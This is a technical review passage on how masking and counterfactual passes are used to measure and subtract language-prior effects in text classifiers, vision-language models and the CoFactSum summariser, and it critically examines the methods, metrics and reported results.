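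Training on masked inputs also changed how important the words appeared to be. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about passages, removing the words that a random search had picked as most important lowered confidence by 55.8 points in the ordinary models and 31.6 points in the models trained on masked inputs. Much of the apparent importance was probably a reaction to strange inputs. But training a model to give the original label from a few leftover words also gives it practice at guessing, so this method may increase guessing in a generator when the aim is to measure it.

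### Black squares and wrong pictures

The choice of replacement matters at least as much for models that accept images. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) asked such models 1,000 questions from ten fields, including chest X-rays, street signs and documents. They used four kinds of image: the right one, a black square, a wrong image from the same field and a wrong image from another field. A judge model, given a caption of the image, decided whether each response treated an unsuitable image as though it supported the question.

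For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a mid-sized open model, the rate was 73.9% with the black square, 37.5% with a wrong image from the same field and 23.7% with one from another field. With the same model and questions, the apparent strength of the prior varied threefold. Pooled across the three kinds of unsuitable image, the rates for ten models ran from 45.0% to 88.2%, so for Qwen the choice of replacement mattered about as much as the choice of model. These rates are probably too high, since human annotators upheld only about 60% of the judge's positive verdicts, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap between a black square and a wrong image.

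A wrong picture gives the model something to describe or object to, and Ahmed and colleagues did not count responses that did so. The output is then partly a reading of the wrong picture, which makes it a poor estimate of what the model would write without one. Wrong pictures are also hard to check. Two annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 items with a wrong image from the same field, compared with 13 of 140 with a black square. (A wrong image that happens to fit the question seems to be rare. An audit found 2 plausible cases in 3,000 pairs.)

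Why would a model answer a question about a black square at all? Ahmed and colleagues point out that the usual training data pair every question with a suitable image, so training never penalises any particular response to a missing or mismatched one. They suppose that the model fills the gap by averaging over the images that usually accompany such a question:

P(answer | question, no image) = Σ P(answer | question, image) × P(image | question)

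where the sum Σ runs over possible images. This is an assumption about the network, and they don't derive it. If it is roughly correct, a blank image gives a researcher nearly what they want, namely the answer the model expects for a typical picture.

"Typical" would mean typical of the pictures people ask about, which often show something wrong. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose medical images that they had not supplied, 200 times for each of five kinds of image. Its diagnoses were heavily skewed towards disease, including heart attacks and melanoma. Subtracting such a masked pass would correct for the model's strong expectation of illness. That might be the right correction for this model, but it isn't evidence of how common the illnesses are.

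Models trained to notice a missing image create the opposite difficulty. After Ahmed and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to decline when the image is missing, it answered as if it could see on only 0.4% of the black squares. Its first words in a masked pass are therefore likely to belong to a refusal, which reveals little about what it would otherwise have guessed. The problem should be smaller later in a sentence, because both passes share the preceding words and a refusal is unlikely after "The image shows three bottles of".

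### Using two masks to separate two biases

A single masked pass can combine several biases. *Counterfactual Inference for Text Classification Debiasing* (Qian, Feng and colleagues, 2021) uses two masked passes to separate two biases in text classifiers. Label bias is a lean towards categories that were common in training. A classifier trained on reviews that were 95% positive may answer "positive" whatever it reads. Keyword bias is a learned association between an irrelevant word and a category, such as between "black" and negative comments.

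Their system, CORSAIR, hides every word to estimate the label bias, since any preference that remains cannot come from the document. To estimate the keyword bias, it hides the main content words and leaves the rest. An automatic keyword extractor picks the content words, which make up about 62% of the text. The corrected score for each category is:

corrected score = f(document) − a × f(everything hidden) − b × f(content hidden)

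where f is the classifier's output and a and b set how much of each masked pass to subtract. CORSAIR tries values between −2 and 2 on a validation set, a set of labelled examples kept aside for tuning, and keeps the pair that works best.

The lean towards common categories is present in both masked passes, because the classifier still has it when some of the words are visible. Rearranging the two subtracted terms shows this:

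a × f(everything hidden) + b × f(content hidden) = (a + b) × f(everything hidden) + b × [f(content hidden) − f(everything hidden)]

The bracket is the effect of the leftover words alone. The partial mask therefore does not isolate keyword bias by itself, and the full mask is needed to separate the two. If a leftover word is real evidence about the category, its effect is also in the bracket, and CORSAIR subtracts it along with the bias.

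Qian and colleagues tried CORSAIR with four classifiers on eleven datasets and measured F1, a score out of 100 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. CORSAIR raised the average score by 5.2 and 7.6 points for two weak classifiers that started at about 30, but by only 1.3 points for each of the two stronger ones. RoBERTa, the best of the four, scored lower with CORSAIR on two of the three smallest datasets. CORSAIR fits a and b to labelled examples, so some of the gain may come from that extra tuning.

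Using only part of the method could give worse results than not using it at all. One of the stronger classifiers, which already used rebalanced training data, scored 45.3 on average without subtraction and 46.7 with the complete method. It scored 40.8 with only the partial mask, and 44.0 with both masks but no tuning of a and b. So even if a masked pass contains a real bias, subtracting it at the wrong strength can lower the score.

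In CORSAIR's formula, the fully masked document is a string of mask symbols, but in practice Qian and colleagues used the average representation of all the training documents. This avoids the unfamiliar symbols, though the classifier was not trained on such an average either.

### Running a whole test without the source

Withholding the source from every item in a test gives an estimate for the whole model. Accuracy without the source measures how well the questions can be answered without it. Researchers also count how often a model answers as if it had the source, whether or not the answer is right. Asadi and colleagues found that leading models confidently described images they had not received in over 60% of cases on average. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, 2026) reports rates of 57.3–75.0% for answers without relevant visual evidence, across 14 models and 19,004 samples.

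The averages don't show how much results differ between kinds of question. Across Ahmed and colleagues' ten fields, the accuracy gained from the right image ranged from 1.2 to 77.3 points. Wording also matters. On a smaller set of questions, telling Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer directly raised its pooled rate of unsupported answers from 44.7% to 89.9%.

Some researchers use runs with the source withheld to clean up a benchmark. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left 23–26% of the questions in three benchmarks. GPT-5.1's accuracy with images on the microscopy benchmark, MicroVQA, then fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, and the models' rankings changed on two of the three benchmarks.

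These figures overstate how many questions were compromised. MicroVQA offers five options, so if three models guessed independently at random, at least one would be correct on about 49% (1 − 0.8³) of the questions, and the filter would remove those questions by chance. The filter also keeps only questions that every model answered incorrectly without the image. A model that repeats its answer when given the image is therefore wrong again, which helps explain how GPT-5.1 could score below the 20% expected from random guessing. This makes the cleaned benchmark closer to a collection of questions on which the prior misleads. Asadi and colleagues advise using the scores only to compare the models used in the filtering.

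These runs also share the problem of the "Obama" example, because a model that gives the same answer with and without the image may still have read it from the image when the image was there. *Mirage Probes* (2026) therefore treats the comparison only as a proxy for whether the model used the image. Testing this directly requires a source that conflicts with the prior.

### Conflict tests on text

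A conflict test uses a source that contradicts what the model learned in training, so the model's answer depends on whether it follows the source or its prior. In Longpre and colleagues' version, a program finds questions whose answer is a name, date or number and replaces that answer throughout the passage with another of the same kind. For example, it changes a passage to say that the United States declared war on Taiwan instead of Germany. When asked whom the United States fought in the First World War, a model should answer "Taiwan" if it follows the passage and will answer "Germany" if it follows its training.

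They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage, and defined a memorisation ratio:

memorisation ratio = original answers / (original answers + substitute answers)

For a question-answering model based on Google's T5, the ratio was 29.5% on questions from its training set. It was 27.1% on new questions whose answers had also occurred in training, but only 1.5% on questions whose answers were new. Much of the prior in this test therefore came from memorizing one training set. On the familiar questions, the ratio rose from below 15% to at least 50% as the model grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. The ratio was also higher for models trained on questions paired with less relevant passages, presumably because those models had learned that passages don't help much.

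The ratio leaves out every answer that is neither the original nor the substitute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives the original answer 15% of the time, the substitute 45% and something else 40%. Its ratio is 25%, which suggests that it mostly follows the passage, but it does so only 45% of the time. Answers that matched neither were common. For example, one altered passage gave "Chile" as the meaning of "El Pollo Loco", a restaurant chain whose name means "the crazy chicken", and the model answered "the oiled bird".

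Some of these failures come from the editing itself. As a control, Longpre and colleagues replaced names with harmless aliases, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter". These swaps made nothing in the passage false, but at least 15% of the time the model still gave an answer that matched neither name. In a sample of those answers, 40% were versions of the original name that strict matching had rejected, and the rest were mostly real errors. Human readers found the intended answer in 82% of altered passages, compared with 91% of the originals, so even a perfectly faithful model would not have scored 100%.

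When the program made an absurd edit, replacing a date or number with a name, the model's memorisation ratio was at least 83% on questions close to its training data. That could be a sensible response to an obviously wrong passage, so plausible edits are better. Wang, Qiu and colleagues cite an estimate that a good edit takes a person four to five minutes to write and check, at a cost of about 80 cents.

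These models date from 2021, and newer ones may behave quite differently. Qwen2.5-7B followed altered passages far more readily in the tests by Abbas and colleagues than the largest T5 model did on familiar questions, although the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

### Strange pictures, poor eyesight and stubborn priors

The picture of the boy who wrote 110 and a picture of a peacock with three legs are both conflict tests for images. Many models answer "2" when asked how many of the peacock's legs are visible. The wrong answer alone doesn't show whether they are relying on what they know about birds or are bad at counting legs.

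Wang, Wu and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (October 2026). They tested five tasks: counting animals' legs, naming an animal's colour, naming a traffic sign's shape, saying which way an object faces and saying how two objects are placed. The test had 650 ordinary images and 510 that contradicted the usual answer, such as a diamond-shaped stop sign. An image generator produced both kinds, so that an artificial look would not distinguish them.

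They then put 16 solved examples of the same task into the prompt, without changing the model. A few examples are unlikely to teach a model to count legs, but they may be enough to make a model that can already count them rely on the image instead of its prior. For the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, accuracy rose by 27.2 points on the contradicting images and by 2.9 points on the ordinary ones. For the 32-billion version, it rose by 15.1 points on the contradicting images and fell by 1.6 on the ordinary ones. Smaller versions gained less, and the examples lowered the 8-billion version's accuracy at judging the direction of objects in contradicting images by 11.5 points.

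The large gain shows that the bigger models could often already get the right answer from the image. The contrast with ordinary images is weaker evidence than it looks, because accuracy there was already near its ceiling. The examples also mixed ordinary and altered images where possible, so they may have taught the model to expect oddities. The counting accuracy of the two largest versions fell by 6 to 7 points on ordinary images, which would fit that explanation, though Wang, Wu and colleagues attribute the fall to unreliable counting.

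A masking experiment in the same study avoids both problems because it uses no examples. The team located the parts of the model's internal image representation that corresponded to "peacock" and similar cues, and blocked attention to them while the model answered, leaving the parts for the legs available. Gemma-4 31B's counting accuracy rose from 40.9% to 58.8%. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen parts helped less on all five tasks, so the gain did not come just from having fewer parts to attend to. Unlike the usual mask, which hides the evidence, this one hides the cue that triggers the prior.

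Items that evoke no prior help to identify poor perception. Wang, Wu and colleagues included abstract versions of their tasks, in which no familiar object suggests an answer, and models did well on these even without examples. They also tested counting on plain drawings of 8 to 16 shapes. The 16 examples gave no consistent improvement on these drawings, and they lowered accuracy for some counts, such as 10 and 15. The drawings contained no familiar object to mislead the model, so those errors must come from weak counting.

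Related items can therefore help narrow down the cause of a mistake. If a model counts three plain bars correctly but answers "2" for the legs of a three-legged peacock, the prior is the likely cause. If it also miscounts the bars, poor perception is enough to explain the error. An answer of "5" for the peacock also points to poor perception, since no prior about birds would suggest it. The ordinary peacock is less useful, because a model can correctly answer "2" without using the image.

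Mousi, Dalvi and colleagues (2026), in *Once Correct, Still Wrong*, pair statements instead of images. Each of their 9,990 pictures from the Middle East and North Africa comes with one true statement and two plausible false ones. A picture of a khanjar, a traditional dagger, for instance, has false statements that call it a ceremonial sword or a hunting knife. They dropped questions that two leading models could both answer without the picture. They then counted how often a model accepted at least one false statement, among the cases where it had accepted the true one:

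rate = (accuracy on the true statement − accuracy on all three) / accuracy on the true statement

Gemma-3-27B accepted 93% of the true statements in Modern Standard Arabic, but in 30% of those cases it also accepted a false one. Counting only cases where the model accepted the true statement is meant to exclude objects it didn't recognise. This works only partly, because a model that accepts every statement also meets the condition. AIN, a model built for Arabic, accepted 97% of the true statements in dialect, but in 79% of those cases it also accepted a false one, so it got all three statements right only about 20% of the time. A tendency to answer "true" would produce the same figures as a cultural prior. Absurd false statements, such as one calling the dagger an umbrella, would help to distinguish the two.

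A low rate can also be misleading. Fanar, another Arabic model, had one partly because it rejected true and false statements alike. Mousi and colleagues therefore advise reading the rate together with accuracy on the true statements.

### Checks on a masked input

- Read what the model writes from the masked source. A refusal, gibberish or a description of a black square is not an estimate of the prior.
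- Give the masked source to a person or a second model and ask for the hidden content. If they can work it out from what remains, the mask leaks.
- Hide the same amount of irrelevant material. If the word's probability changes about as much, the masking itself is responsible.
- Repeat the measurement with a different kind of replacement, and distrust a result that appears with only one.
- For a realistic edit, also try a harmless one, such as an alias, to find out how much damage editing does by itself.
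- Test the same skill on an item where no prior suggests an answer, before blaming the prior for a mistake.

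## A summarisation system that combines masking with counterfactual training

CoCo masks the source to evaluate a finished summary. CoFactSum, a system by Dong and colleagues, instead masks it during generation and lowers the probability of words the model would be likely to produce without the relevant parts of the document.

It estimates those probabilities in two ways. Dong and colleagues' Explicit Counterfactual Masking runs the summariser a second time on a masked source, and their Implicit Counterfactual Training trains a second decoder to represent the prior. The summariser, a 2020 model called PEGASUS, does not change.

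### Important and irrelevant content

In CoCo's causal graph, a single arrow runs from the document to the summary. Dong and colleagues split the document into important and irrelevant information and give each part its own arrow, with a third arrow from the language prior. They treat both the prior and the irrelevant information as biases, so the counterfactual keeps those two and removes only the important information:

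effect of the important information = Y(important, irrelevant, prior) − Y(0, irrelevant, prior)

In *Enhancing Factual Consistency in Text Summarization via Counterfactual Debiasing*, the later conference version of the paper, Ling, Xie and colleagues give the example of a news story about Bapchild Cricket Club, whose batsmen all failed to score. A faulty summary says that a 10-year-old boy hit one run in his first match. They attribute the boy to the language prior, because the article mentions no such person, and the "one run" to irrelevant content, because an opposing player had joked that the team only needed to hit a wall to get one.

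The conference version also defines important information as information relevant to the reference summary, which a journalist wrote, and the prior as general knowledge of language, such as grammar and syntax. Neither definition fits the system well. Knowledge of grammar would not lead a model to write "a 10-year-old boy". A new article has no reference summary, so CoFactSum has to identify important information from the model's attention.

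That substitution is a problem in the cricket example because attention shows, at best, what the model is using, whether or not it should be. When the model writes "one", its attention presumably falls on the player's joke. The mask then hides the joke, "one" becomes less likely in the masked pass, and the subtraction does little to correct the mistake. Masking would therefore tend to preserve this kind of error, which is one of the two kinds that Dong and colleagues set out to remove.

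It is also doubtful that irrelevant content acts mainly as a bias. Dong and colleagues forced PEGASUS to attend to increasing shares of irrelevant content, and its factual consistency scores fell. But the scores would also fall if this just left less attention for the important content.

Suhara and Alikaniotis (2024), in *Source Identification in Abstractive Summarization*, removed the irrelevant content instead. They had expert annotators mark the sentences that contributed to each summary, and gave PEGASUS only those sentences. They measured ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that a summary shares, in order, with the reference. The score rose slightly on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail (CNN/DM), from 35.54 to 36.16, but fell from 45.38 to 40.44 on XSum's BBC articles, where some of the new summaries contained hallucinations. The other sentences evidently gave the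 model useful context on XSum, so subtracting their effect may make summaries worse there.

### Choosing one word

For each word of the summary, CoFactSum goes through these steps:

1. Run PEGASUS on the full source and the summary so far, and record the probability of every possible next word.
2. Rank the source words by cross-attention, the weight that the decoder gives to each part of the source as it makes this prediction. Replace the top 10% (on XSum) or 50% (on CNN/DM) with mask symbols.
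3. Run PEGASUS on the masked source with the same preceding words.
4. Run the counterfactual decoder on the full source with the same preceding words.
5. Estimate how likely the summary is to go wrong at this point, and convert the estimate into an adjustment between 0 and 1.
6. Subtract the results of steps 3 and 4 from the full pass, and choose the next word from the resulting scores.

As a formula:

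score = P(full pass) − adjustment × [a × P(masked pass) + b × P(counterfactual decoder)]

where a and b are the contrast strengths. Both are 0.15 on XSum. On CNN/DM, a is 0.05 and b is 0.01.

In another of Dong and colleagues' examples, an article reports that staff at four takeaways may have been working in the UK illegally. PEGASUS's summary adds that there were more than 100 of them and that the takeaways were in Cardiff, neither of which the article mentions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the summary so far ends with "at takeaways in" and the adjustment is 0.75:

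| Next word | Full pass | Masked pass | Counterfactual decoder | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiff | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.249 |
| the | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.266 |

"Cardiff" ranks first in the full pass, but "the" has the higher score, and the sentence can continue with "the UK", which the article supports. CoFactSum's actual summary describes "an operation targeting illegal immigrants working in the takeaway food industry". It avoids both errors, partly by being less specific, and omits the number of takeaways, which the article gives.

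The subtraction can change which word is chosen only when the leading scores are fairly close. On XSum it lowers a word's score by at most 0.30 (the sum of a and b), so a word that leads by more than that in the full pass always stays ahead. On CNN/DM the limit is 0.06. As a result, many correct words that the prior also predicts are still chosen. Xu and Durrett (2021), in *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution*, found that BART, a similar summariser, assigned almost all the probability to "Khan" after "Sadiq" even without the article. CoFactSum would lower the score for "Khan" but still choose it, and would do the same for a wrong word predicted with equal confidence.

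Dong and colleagues tuned the size of the mask separately for each dataset, and the sizes don't match how much of an article a summary draws on. In the sample that Suhara and Alikaniotis studied, about 30% of an article's sentences contributed to PEGASUS's summary on XSum, but only 15% contributed to a typical summary sentence on CNN/DM. CoFactSum uses the much larger mask on CNN/DM. (The mask hides words for a single prediction, so the percentages are not directly comparable.)

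### Training the counterfactual decoder

PEGASUS has an encoder, which turns the source into a list of vectors, and a decoder, which draws on those vectors as it writes. Dong and colleagues train the second decoder on articles and their reference summaries. For each word of a reference, they use attention to split the source vectors into an important and an irrelevant group. The decoder predicts the word once from each group, and training then reduces the sum of three losses:

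- The unlikelihood loss is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability that the decoder gives the reference word when it attends to the important group. With p at 0.9 the loss is 2.30, and with p at 0.1 it is 0.11, so the decoder learns not to predict the right word from the right evidence.
- The cross-entropy loss is −log p, where p is now the probability from the irrelevant group. Here 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and 0.1 gives 2.30, so the decoder learns to predict the right word from the wrong evidence.
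- The third loss is the negative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It pushes the two predictions apart across the whole vocabulary. It has a weight of 0.01, compared with 1 for each of the others, perhaps because the divergence has no upper limit and could otherwise swamp them.

The resulting decoder does not quite represent the language prior. In the graph, that prior is what PEGASUS would write without the important information, but the unlikelihood loss trains the decoder to avoid the right word when that information is present. This may help the subtraction, since subtracting a low probability for the right word leaves that word's score almost unchanged. But it also means that the decoder's output does not measure the strength of PEGASUS's prior. The decoder also receives one group at a time in training but the whole source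 in use, so its training does not directly determine what it does with both groups together.

The cross-entropy loss probably has an extra benefit on XSum. Suhara and Alikaniotis's annotators judged that 52% of XSum's reference summaries could not be written from the article and another 18% could be only partly, compared with 8% and 4% for CNN/DM. A decoder that learns to produce XSum references from irrelevant text will learn to add unsupported details, which CoFactSum should subtract.

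The encoder and the word embeddings stay frozen during this training. Both decoders therefore receive the same vectors for the same source, and any difference between their predictions comes from how they use those vectors. If the encoder changed too, the subtraction would include differences in how the two systems encode the document.

Freezing the encoder doesn't separate the groups cleanly, however. As with blocked attention, information has already spread between words, so the vector for "takeaways" may contain something about the workers' legal status. *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (Papi, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) raises the same concern about systems that transcribe and translate speech. The masked pass has less of this problem because it hides words before the encoder processes them.

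The masked pass takes more computation than the counterfactual decoder. Each new mask requires another run of the encoder over the whole article, while the decoder can reuse the existing vectors. Ling and colleagues describe the extra computation as slight and proportional to the length of the summary, but their example is the decoder. PEGASUS's summaries on XSum are about 20 tokens long, and CoFactSum keeps 12 drafts at a time as it writes. If each draft needs its own mask at every token, that makes about 240 encodings instead of one.

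### Subtracting more where an error is likely

Dong and colleagues argue that the same contrast strength is unlikely to suit every word, so they train a small predictor to score each word's risk of error between 0 and 1. The predictor compares the decoder's internal state in the full pass with its state in the masked pass. They train it on summaries that contain errors, labelling each word inconsistent if it differs from the reference and consistent otherwise.

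The raw scores jumped around from word to word, so CoFactSum smooths them:

adjustment = 1 − (2 × risk − 1)² if the risk is 0.5 or less, and 1 if it is higher

A risk of 0.25 gives an adjustment of 1 − (−0.5)² = 0.75, which reduces each contrast strength on XSum from 0.15 to about 0.11. Risks of 0.05 and 0.10 give adjustments of 0.19 and 0.36, so the subtraction is substantial even when the predicted risk of an error is low.

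The predictor's labels are rough because a faithful word counts as an error if the journalist chose a different one, and an unsupported word counts as consistent if it also appears in the reference, which must happen often on XSum. The adjustment also applies equally to every candidate for the next word, so it cannot single out "Cardiff". It can only increase the subtraction at that point, and the other two estimates have to show which candidates depend on the prior.

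### Negative scores and beam search

The score can be negative because it is a difference of probabilities. With the XSum settings and an adjustment of 1, a word with a probability of 0.02 in the full pass and 0.10 in each of the other two runs scores 0.02 − 0.03 = −0.01. A negative score means the word is several times more likely without the important information than with it, so the source is strong evidence against the word.

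Negative scores are a problem for beam search, which CoFactSum uses to write summaries. Beam search extends several drafts in parallel and keeps those with the highest total log-probability, but a negative number has no logarithm. The published descriptions give no rule for this case. Treating a negative score as zero would rule the word out, which seems harmless because only words that are already fairly unlikely in the full pass can fall below zero.

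The scores also no longer add up to 1, which could matter more. On XSum they add up to 1 − 0.30 × adjustment, which is 0.70 where the predictor rates an error as very likely and 0.89 where the adjustment is 0.36. Unless the software rescales the scores, the combined score for all continuations of a draft flagged as likely to contain an error falls by up to 30%, and beam search will tend to drop that draft in favour of another. The adjustment would then affect the choice between drafts as well as between words.

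Later systems such as *DeCoRe* (2024) subtract log probabilities, which avoids negative probabilities but can promote very unlikely words. *MACD* (2026), a method for models that describe videos, therefore adds a plausibility cutoff. CoFactSum has less need for one because its subtraction never raises a word's score.

### Results on two news datasets

Dong and colleagues compared CoFactSum with plain PEGASUS using ROUGE-L and five measures of factual consistency. QAFactEval and QAGS are question-and-answer methods, and FactCC is a classifier that predicts whether the document entails the summary. The other two measures extract subject-relation-object facts from the summary and the document and compare them. The closed version takes the relation from a fixed list, and the open version uses the wording between the subject and the object. Ling and colleagues later added CoCo.

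| Measure | CNN/DM, PEGASUS | CNN/DM, CoFactSum | XSum, PEGASUS | XSum, CoFactSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 40.48 | 39.94 | 39.06 | 37.23 |
| QAFactEval | 89.25 | 90.18 | 41.49 | 43.15 |
| QAGS | 75.52 | 75.94 | 21.47 | 22.99 |
| FactCC | 39.43 | 43.48 | 25.29 | 24.43 |
| Fact triples, closed | 53.64 | 57.45 | 6.17 | 10.47 |
| Fact triples, open | 67.86 | 72.38 | 3.72 | 9.27 |
| CoCo | 47.54 | 49.85 | 15.09 | 16.10 |
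| Average (without CoCo) | 52.81 | 53.91 | 29.34 | 29.65 |

On CNN/DM, every measure of consistency improved and ROUGE-L fell by only half a point. On XSum, ROUGE-L fell by 1.83 points and FactCC by 0.86, while the two triple measures rose by 4.30 and 5.55.

The average in the last row gives half the weight to ROUGE-L and half to the mean of the consistency measures. On XSum, it rises only if the triples are included. Without them, it falls from 34.24 to 33.71 on XSum but rises from 54.27 to 54.90 on CNN/DM. The open triples probably reward copying, because a summary that repeats the article's wording between two names will match more easily. The gain in CoCo is also weak evidence, because CoCo measures roughly what CoFactSum is meant to increase.

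CoFactSum's closest competitor was CLIFF, which trains the summariser to distinguish faithful summaries from unfaithful ones and needs no subtraction during generation. On XSum, the two systems scored within 0.2 points of each other on QAFactEval and QAGS. CLIFF had the higher ROUGE-L, at 38.14, but CoFactSum scored much higher on the triples.

The human comparison is more favourable to CoFactSum. Three annotators compared its summaries with those of plain PEGASUS on 100 samples. For consistency with the article, they preferred CoFactSum in 17.33% of comparisons on CNN/DM and 29.33% on XSum, and PEGASUS in 2.00% and 8.67% respectively, with ties in the rest. If each dataset had 300 judgements, as the percentages suggest, CoFactSum won 52 to 6 on CNN/DM and 88 to 26 on XSum. Three judgements of the same summary are not independent, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than those counts imply.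 CLIFF won about as often as it lost on both datasets.

The large number of ties on CNN/DM is unsurprising, since a subtraction of at most 0.06 will often leave the summary unchanged.

The annotators also judged which summary was more informative. On CNN/DM the systems were almost even. On XSum, CoFactSum won 22.00% of comparisons and lost 12.33%, even though its ROUGE-L had dropped. One likely reason for the drop is that XSum's references contain details the source articles don't support. A model that guesses such a detail correctly scores higher on ROUGE-L than one that leaves it out, although the second summary is more faithful. The drop is therefore not good evidence that readers learn less from CoFactSum's summaries.

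### What each part contributes

Dong and colleagues removed each part of CoFactSum in turn and measured the effect on consistency, using 3,000 XSum articles. The average in this test uses ROUGE-L and only three consistency measures, so it isn't comparable with the earlier average.

| Version | ROUGE-L | QAGS | Triples, closed | Triples, open | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CoFactSum | 37.23 | 23.44 | 9.84 | 8.96 | 25.66 |
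| Without the adjustment | 37.64 | 22.79 | 8.00 | 7.68 | 25.23 |
| Without masking | 37.89 | 22.95 | 7.29 | 7.70 | 25.27 |
| Without the counterfactual decoder | 38.50 | 21.68 | 5.97 | 4.36 | 24.59 |
| Plain PEGASUS | 39.06 | 21.29 | 5.71 | 3.77 | 24.66 |

The version without the counterfactual decoder uses only masking and the adjustment, and its average is slightly below that of plain PEGASUS. Its three consistency scores rose by 0.26 to 0.59 points, but ROUGE-L fell by 0.56. The version with the decoder and the adjustment but no masking averaged 25.27, achieving more than half of the full system's gain.

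Adding masking to those two parts raised the average by another 0.39 points, so masking appears to help in combination. But it also increases the total amount subtracted. The limit on that total is 0.30 with both estimates and 0.15 with only one, unless the remaining contrast strength is raised to compensate. This comparison therefore can't rule out that the decoder would do just as well without masking at a strength of 0.30.

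Removing the adjustment while keeping the same contrast strengths moved all four scores back towards PEGASUS's. This is surprising because the adjustment is never more than 1, so removing it should make the subtraction at least as strong at every word and move the summaries further from PEGASUS's. The unscaled totals could explain this. With a constant adjustment, every draft loses the same share of its score at each word, while a varying adjustment penalises drafts that look suspicious. If so, much of the adjustment's benefit comes from choosing better drafts, and that benefit would disappear if the scores were rescaled to add up to 1 at each step. Nobody seems to have tested this.

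Removing any one of the decoder's three losses lowered the average, to 25.25 without the unlikelihood loss, 24.91 without the cross-entropy loss and 24.84 without the divergence loss. The divergence loss made the largest difference despite its weight of only 0.01, although gaps of this size could partly reflect chance variation between training runs.

### Fixed masks and excessive subtraction

Dong and colleagues also compared CoFactSum's changing mask with fixed masks like CoCo's. On XSum, they fixed what the masked pass hides and what the counterfactual decoder attends to.

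| What the mask hides | ROUGE-L | QAGS | Triples, closed | Triples, open | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most-attended words, chosen anew each time | 37.23 | 23.44 | 9.84 | 8.96 | 25.66 |
| Named entities | 32.93 | 21.51 | 9.66 | 8.54 | 23.08 |
| Sentences with a named entity | 35.34 | 20.51 | 7.90 | 5.30 | 23.29 |
| Whole document | 38.08 | 20.95 | 7.77 | 4.80 | 24.63 |

Hiding all the named entities gave almost the same triple scores as the changing mask but lowered ROUGE-L by another 4.3 points. Hiding whole sentences, which had been CoCo's best choice on XSum, did poorly here. Hiding the whole document kept ROUGE-L high but left the average at about the level of plain PEGASUS.

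Dong and colleagues conclude that the decoder needs different information for different words, and the results fit that view. But the results don't show that attention finds the right information, because the comparison doesn't include a changing mask that picks words at random. Such a mask would also avoid hiding the same names throughout the summary. The contrast strengths may also favour the attention-based changing mask, if Dong and colleagues tuned them for it and reused them for the fixed masks.

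They also tried increasing the contrast strengths. ROUGE-L fell steadily, while the consistency scores rose and then fell. The later fall makes sense because the prior supplies grammar and the second halves of names. If the subtraction removes enough of those words, the sentence no longer states a clear fact to check against the article.

### Attention as a guide to importance

Attention is convenient because the full pass already produces it at every word, but it does not reliably show which parts of the source a prediction depends on.

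The most relevant test used PEGASUS and the same two datasets. Suhara and Alikaniotis ranked each article's sentences by the cross-attention they received, averaged over all of the decoder's layers and attention heads (the separate attention mechanisms in each layer). They compared this ranking with the annotators' choices, using a measure on which a perfect ranking scores 1. Attention scored 0.48 on XSum and 0.35 on CNN/DM. LexRank, which ranks sentences by how central they are to the article and doesn't use the summary, scored 0.53 and 0.42.

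Removing each sentence and measuring how much less likely the summary became worked far better, with scores of 0.78 and 0.81. But this is itself a form of masking, and using it to decide what to mask at every word would take a lot of computation. A test on whole sentences also doesn't show how well attention ranks individual words for a single prediction. Still, the result is poor for attention, the signal CoFactSum relies on.

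Xu and Durrett tested rankings of individual words, using BART on XSum. They showed the model only the top-ranked words, or masked those words, and measured how well it could still predict the next word of its summary. The best method was integrated gradients, which tracks how the prediction responds as the input changes gradually from all mask symbols to the real article. Ranking words by masking them one at a time fell behind when they removed many words, perhaps because the model could still get a masked fact from other mentions of it.

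Xu and Durrett also found that 17.6% of the tokens in BART's XSum summaries were nearly as predictable without the article, even for a version of BART with no training in summarisation. The article may contain no important content for such words, but CoFactSum still masks a tenth of it. This is mostly harmless, because the masked pass will then resemble the full pass and still reveal the prior.

Some attention heads are much more informative than others about the effect of removing text. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, tested newer language models on datasets including CNN/DM. For one model, Phi-3.5-mini, the average attention over all heads predicted this effect poorly. They then learned a weight for each head from the effects of random removals, and the weighted average performed about as well as methods that need dozens of extra runs of the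 model for each text. Learning the weights took the equivalent of about 64,000 runs, but this was needed only once, and each later use took less than half the time of a single run. This method would suit a system like CoFactSum, which needs a new ranking at every word.

Good weights for the heads would show more accurately what the model is using, but they would not solve the problem with the cricket joke, because the model would still be using the wrong sentence.

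### Replications and later systems

No independent replication of CoFactSum appears to exist. The conference version repeats the original results, adds the CoCo scores and releases the code. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that the system still needs testing on large language models. All their results come from PEGASUS, which is far weaker than current models and probably makes more unsupported additions on XSum than they would.

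Later methods also correct each word as the model writes it, but they estimate the prior differently. DeCoRe leaves the source intact and gets its second set of probabilities by disabling the attention heads that retrieve information from the text. MACD chooses which objects and frames of a video to mask for the particular model it is correcting.

*A Cause-Effect Look at Alleviating Hallucination of Knowledge-grounded Dialogue Generation* (2024) describes a method that subtracts the output of a counterfactual run and weakens the subtraction as the reply gets longer. Both runs share the preceding words, so they become more alike as the reply grows, and a constant subtraction would increasingly remove words that the reply needs. CoFactSum does not make this adjustment, although its masked pass should have the same problem.

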